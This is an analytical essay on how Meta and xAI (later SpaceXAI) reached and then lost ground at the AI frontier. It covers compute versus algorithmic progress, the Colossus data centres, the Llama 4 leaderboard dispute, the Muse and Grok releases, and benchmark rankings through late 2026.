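
### Compute as a substitute for better methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the statistical method behind the ECI, put this improvement at about sixfold a year. By comparison, Epoch found that the largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year.

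If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, a company whose methods are a year out of date can make up for it by using six times the compute. Grok 3's roughly tenfold compute advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then make up for methods more than a year behind. Relying on extra compute seems to me the wrong way to build the best model, but a reasonable way for a newcomer to reach the leaders quickly.

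*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much faster rate. It finds that the least compute any model needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. A reader objected in a comment on LessWrong that this result came mostly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used large amounts of compute on those models to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less compute. If the reader is right, the estimate is too high, and both companies did use compute to make up for a weakness in their methods.

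Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, more than training compute, had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a third of the lower estimate for Grok 3, which was almost two years old by the end of that year.

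The usual reply is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but lists compute for experiments as one of the things needed to develop them. Kaplan largely agrees, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A big cluster might therefore have helped xAI by letting its staff test more ideas, even if the final run was larger than necessary. The size of the final run doesn't measure this benefit, and xAI has published too little about its experiments for outsiders to estimate it.

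### Other reasons for the speed

Experienced staff probably best explain xAI's speed in its first year. Its founders came from leading labs, and they produced Grok 1 long before Colossus existed. Meta's researchers had also built OPT before Llama. But experience and compute together don't guarantee success. Inflection, a start-up led by a co-founder of DeepMind, trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when that was among the largest runs in the world. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier.

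Published research made it easier for any developer to catch up. Meta described the training of Llama 3.1 405B in detail in July 2024, and DeepSeek published its recipe for training a reasoning model in January 2025. This helps explain why newcomers could catch up at all, but not why xAI did when most others with access to the same papers did not.

The effects of money and compute are hard to separate because so much of the money went on GPUs. Epoch estimates that the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus cost $5.3 billion. SpaceX reported capital spending on AI of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Few start-ups could have raised that much, so a lack of funding may explain the shortage of competitors as much as a lack of skill does.

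A newcomer can also learn from its rivals' models by training on their outputs. In December 2023 Grok refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the web was full of ChatGPT text and xAI had accidentally picked some up. This shows that Grok's training data included some of a rival's outputs, but not that they made Grok much better. Training on rivals' outputs would also help a company more in getting close to the leaders than in passing them.

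Staff and published methods seem to account for most of xAI's progress up to Grok 2, while Colossus probably helped xAI reach Grok 3's quality some months sooner. For Meta, the evidence that compute sped up progress comes mostly from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 47 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored almost 16 points higher a year later.

### Colossus 2 and the contract with Anthropic

xAI's second Memphis data centre is a harder test of the idea that compute buys speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to February 2025. The first 110,000 GPUs were running by October, and another 110,000 by April 2026. At least 220,000 more had followed by June, bringing the site to the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, four times the capacity of Colossus 1. xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power the site quickly.

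In a November 2026 report listed on its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre. It is the largest by computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, ahead by electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. These estimates are often off by more than that difference.

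SpaceX doesn't keep all this compute for Grok. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX's June prospectus put this at about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The GPUs are split between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic had already announced that it was taking all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000, so roughly 105,000 are at Colossus 2, just under a quarter of that site's GPUs in June.

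The deal has since grown. Anthropic's listing documents, filed on 26 October, describe spending of up to $120.5 billion and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. At Google's price, Anthropic's extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 more GPUs. If SpaceX supplied both customers from Colossus 2, the two would use nearly all of the GPUs there in June. This is a rough estimate, and Epoch expects the site to grow by almost two-thirds by early 2027, so SpaceX may still have plenty of GPUs left for its own models.

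SpaceX's reason for renting so much computing capacity to a competitor is disputed. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If so, adding up the GPUs at several sites overstates what xAI could use for a single training run. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. The rental income is also an obvious attraction, since SpaceX's whole AI business had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $273 million a month.

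Excluding Anthropic's share under the June terms, SpaceX had about four times as much compute in mid-2026 as xAI had at the end of 2024, when it was training Grok 3. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's statement in May that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2, but the model was still unreleased in early December. Meanwhile, Anthropic was releasing frontier models and renting SpaceX's GPUs to help run its business.

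## What happened to the pace after Llama 4 and Grok 4

A company can reach the frontier with one good release, but to stay there it has to improve as fast as its rivals. The frontier advances about 14 ECI points a year, so a company that releases nothing for six months falls about 7 points further behind, almost as much as the gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Neither Meta nor xAI kept the position it had reached with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4, respectively. Meta's next major release, Llama 4, was a clear step back, and Meta took another year to follow it. xAI kept releasing models but still fell behind. Both companies were close to the leaders again by September 2026, though it's doubtful that either still was by the end of October.

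### What went wrong with Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from an "experimental" version of Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. LMArena ranks models by visitors' preferences, so a chattier model can rise without getting better at anything else. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

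*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by Shivalika Singh, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, because some variants will do well by luck.

An anonymous post in Chinese, supposedly by a Meta employee, made a more serious allegation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the post-training data. That would have made the scores nearly worthless. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, called the claim untrue and blamed the model's uneven quality on early problems with the software that other companies used to run it.

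Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about LMArena, but it doesn't show that Meta trained on test questions. LeCun ran a separate research group at Meta and left to start his own company.

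The leaderboard dispute probably hurt Meta's reputation more than it hurt anyone's understanding of the model. Llama 4 would have disappointed even with an honest leaderboard entry, because Maverick was so far behind its rivals on the ECI.

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta's new AI leadership was discussing whether to abandon it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, blamed technical decisions, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned text to its experts. If that is right, Meta used more compute on Behemoth than on any earlier Llama and wasted much of it through avoidable mistakes.

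### Meta's reorganisation and the Muse models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by replacing the people in charge. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang became head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, 368 days after Llama 4. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. Meta said it could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It kept the weights closed, which it had not done since the first Llama model.

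Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model did worse on agentic work, which involves carrying out long tasks with software tools. It scored 1,427 on one test of office work, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

Muse Spark compares less favorably on the ECI, where Epoch AI scored it at 154.57. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.72, 118 days earlier. That lag is much shorter than Maverick's 205 days but much longer than Llama 3.1 405B's 33 days. But a score just 0.2 points higher would have put Muse Spark ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro and shortened the lag.

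Meta then released models much faster, with Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, 1.2 on 5 August and 1.3 on 2 September. Version 1.1 scored 51, up from 43 for the original on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Human judges put Meta in a similar place. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that version 1.1 ranked sixth on Arena, formerly LMArena.

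The September release shows how hard it is to close the last few points. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave the generally available version 61, four points more than version 1.2 had scored four weeks earlier. But Anthropic had meanwhile raised the top score from 63 to 66, so Meta's deficit shrank only from six points to five. A stronger setting, available only to Meta's partners, reached 62.

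Meta also returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described as small enough to run on a laptop. This was a much more limited release than Llama 3.1, which was Meta's best model at the time. The strongest Muse models remain closed.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes their improvement on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models, trained at Prometheus, Meta's new gigawatt-scale data centre. In *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, Chen (2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). That was Meta's best placing since Llama 3.1.

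Muse Ember, the newest model in the family, followed on 9 November. It is a small model and wasn't meant to compete with the leading ones. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) pitches it as a cheap model for routine work that matches Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost.

Meta averaged 43 days between releases from Muse Spark to Muse Ember, excluding Glimmer, compared with 193 for Llama. However, most of these releases seem to have been updates. The two larger releases, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder, were 187 days apart, so Meta may be producing new flagship base models no faster than it did with Llama.

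### Grok after Grok 4

xAI released six main versions of Grok in the fourteen months after Grok 4. Now part of SpaceX, the company goes by the name SpaceXAI.

| Release | Date | Base model | Independent result at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Unclear | Second on LMArena |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | Unclear | Four points below Grok 4.3 on Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | Probably not Grok 4's | One point above Muse Spark |
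| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | New | Fourth, six points behind the leader |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.5's, trained further | Two points behind the leader |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | New | – |
| Grok 4.8 | In beta since November 2026 | Apparently new | – |

The base models before July are hard to identify. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) repeats Musk's statement that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. Grok 4.3 would then have had about 500 billion, a sixth of the 3 trillion that Musk's earlier comments implied for Grok 4. If both statements are right, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 can't share a base model, and xAI moved to much smaller models after Grok 4.

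Grok 4.3's standing depended a lot on which tests were used. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) placed it just above Muse Spark in April. On the version of Artificial Analysis' index in use by July, Grok 4.3 was five points below Muse Spark and 22 below Claude Fable 5. xAI had therefore fallen well behind by spring 2026, even though it released a new version every two or three months.

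Grok 4.5 closed most of that gap and ranked fourth. Within nine days, however, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot released three better models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). That left Grok 4.5 seventh at best.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the next model as a continuation of Grok 4.5, with longer supplementary training and more reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only two of Anthropic's. The update brought the company closer to the leader than the new base model had.

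In June 2026, Musk reportedly promised a new model trained from scratch every month. But Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* mentions only frequent releases in rapid cycles, so the exact promise is uncertain. SpaceXAI released models almost monthly that summer, at intervals of 35 and 40 days, but only Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 had new base models, and they came 75 days apart. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company credited Grok 4.7's results to its new base model.

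No general release followed for at least another 75 days. Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by 10 November, but Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from a software consultancy, reported that it was still in beta at the end of the month, with no published benchmark results or release date. SpaceXAI missed the monthly target by a wide margin. Still, two new base models in 75 days is a much faster pace than xAI's earlier average of one roughly every 236 days.

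### Why Grok 5 is late

Musk planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unreleased in early December, at least eight months late. The delay is partly a matter of naming, since SpaceXAI could have called Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.7 "Grok 5" but seems to have kept the name for a much larger model.

Grok 5's size is therefore one likely cause of its delay. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("How Strong Can Grok 5 Really Be?", 2026) reports that in April 2026 Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with the 6 trillion parameters originally planned for Grok 5 and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he said the company planned to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. Each change gave the engineers more to do, and larger models take longer to train on the same hardware.

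Musk has also said that Grok 4.8 took longer partly because the company rewrote its software. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that engineers replaced the tools for reinforcement learning and for running models with new ones in C and C++. The rewrite could easily have held up Grok 5 too, but if the team finished around November, it started too late to explain much of the missed first-quarter deadline. Musk put the work at six to eight months, which would mean a start between March and May.

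The departures of xAI's founders fit that deadline better. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025, and Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu left in February 2026. By then, about half of the twelve founders had gone. xAI also merged with SpaceX that month. Losing senior researchers during a merger would slow most companies down, though there is no direct evidence that it delayed Grok 5. The losses also can't have severely hampered the company for long, because Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were its best releases in a year.

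A shortage of computing power looks less likely. The contract with Anthropic ties up some of Colossus 2, but SpaceXAI had enough left to train several large models at once. That may have slowed Grok 5, however, if it had to share staff and chips with the other models.

### Musk's claims and the independent scores

Musk's predictions about when Grok would lead have been unreliable. In November 2025, he predicted that it would be first on LMArena by January, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*. xAI didn't release its next main model until February.

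Musk has been more accurate about existing models. In July he called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Artificial Analysis put it two points below Claude Opus 4.8. The next day he said Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

In August Musk resumed his predictions, saying Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In the company's own tests, Grok 4.7 easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on legal tasks and chip design but trailed GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Results that a company selects for its own launch are weak support for so broad a claim, even if Musk meant only the models available in August.

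In reply to a question on 10 November, Musk said Grok 4.8 could not beat Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months. The concession is more informative than the forecast because it went against his commercial interest and he had access to the unreleased model.

### The latest rankings

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third and SpaceXAI fourth among AI developers on 4 September. Muse Wonder Full then moved Meta up to second in October, behind Anthropic.

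Neither result held when the tests next changed. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with a score of 50, so Meta and SpaceXAI could be no higher than fourth among developers unless one of them tied with Gemini 4 Argon. Google took first place a day later with Gemini 4 Carbon.

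Meta's second place was less secure than it looked. Muse Wonder Full had been three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra two weeks earlier, but on version 5, GPT-6 Astra was second with 57 and Muse Wonder Full was not in the top six, although it came first on a test of reading long PDF documents. Meta may have tuned its models too closely to the older public tests, or the new tests may stress skills that Muse lacks.

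SpaceXAI's position is harder to judge because Grok 4.7 has no published score on version 5. Grok 4.6 scores 31 on its current Artificial Analysis page, which uses categories that match version 5. On that version, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and even Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36. Grok 4.7 is presumably better than Grok 4.6, but it would have to score far above 31 to be near the top.

### Is leading harder, or were these setbacks temporary?

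Catching up may be easier than leading, which would explain these records. Followers can use published methods and rivals' outputs, but these shortcuts help less as they approach the leaders, who have to discover what works next. The summer of 2026 supports this view. Only two developers had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in early June, but six did by mid-July, which suggests that getting close to the leaders is no longer rare.

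Alternatively, each company may have had a temporary organisational problem. The evidence for this is clearer for Meta. Its results fell sharply with Llama 4, it replaced its leadership and rebuilt its methods, and about 14 months later it had a model in second place. A general difficulty in leading the field would not explain why Maverick compared so much worse with its rivals than Llama 3.1 had. SpaceXAI's decline and recovery also roughly coincide with the departures and the merger, though its problems are less well documented.

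Google returned to first place in October, which shows that a company can fall behind and lead again. But its recovery is an imperfect precedent for SpaceXAI, because Google had led before and has far more computing power.

I think organisational trouble explains most of how far Meta fell, and probably a good part of xAI's slide. It doesn't explain why neither company reached first place after recovering. Public rankings also don't show the full gap, because the leading developers have stronger models they haven't released. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind in model performance and development.

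Grok 5 could change this assessment if it takes a clear lead. By Musk's forecast, it will arrive between mid-January and mid-February 2027. If the best models keep improving at their recent pace, they will gain about 3 more points on the ECI between the date of his forecast and Grok 5's release, so beating Opus 5.5 may no longer be enough for a clear lead.
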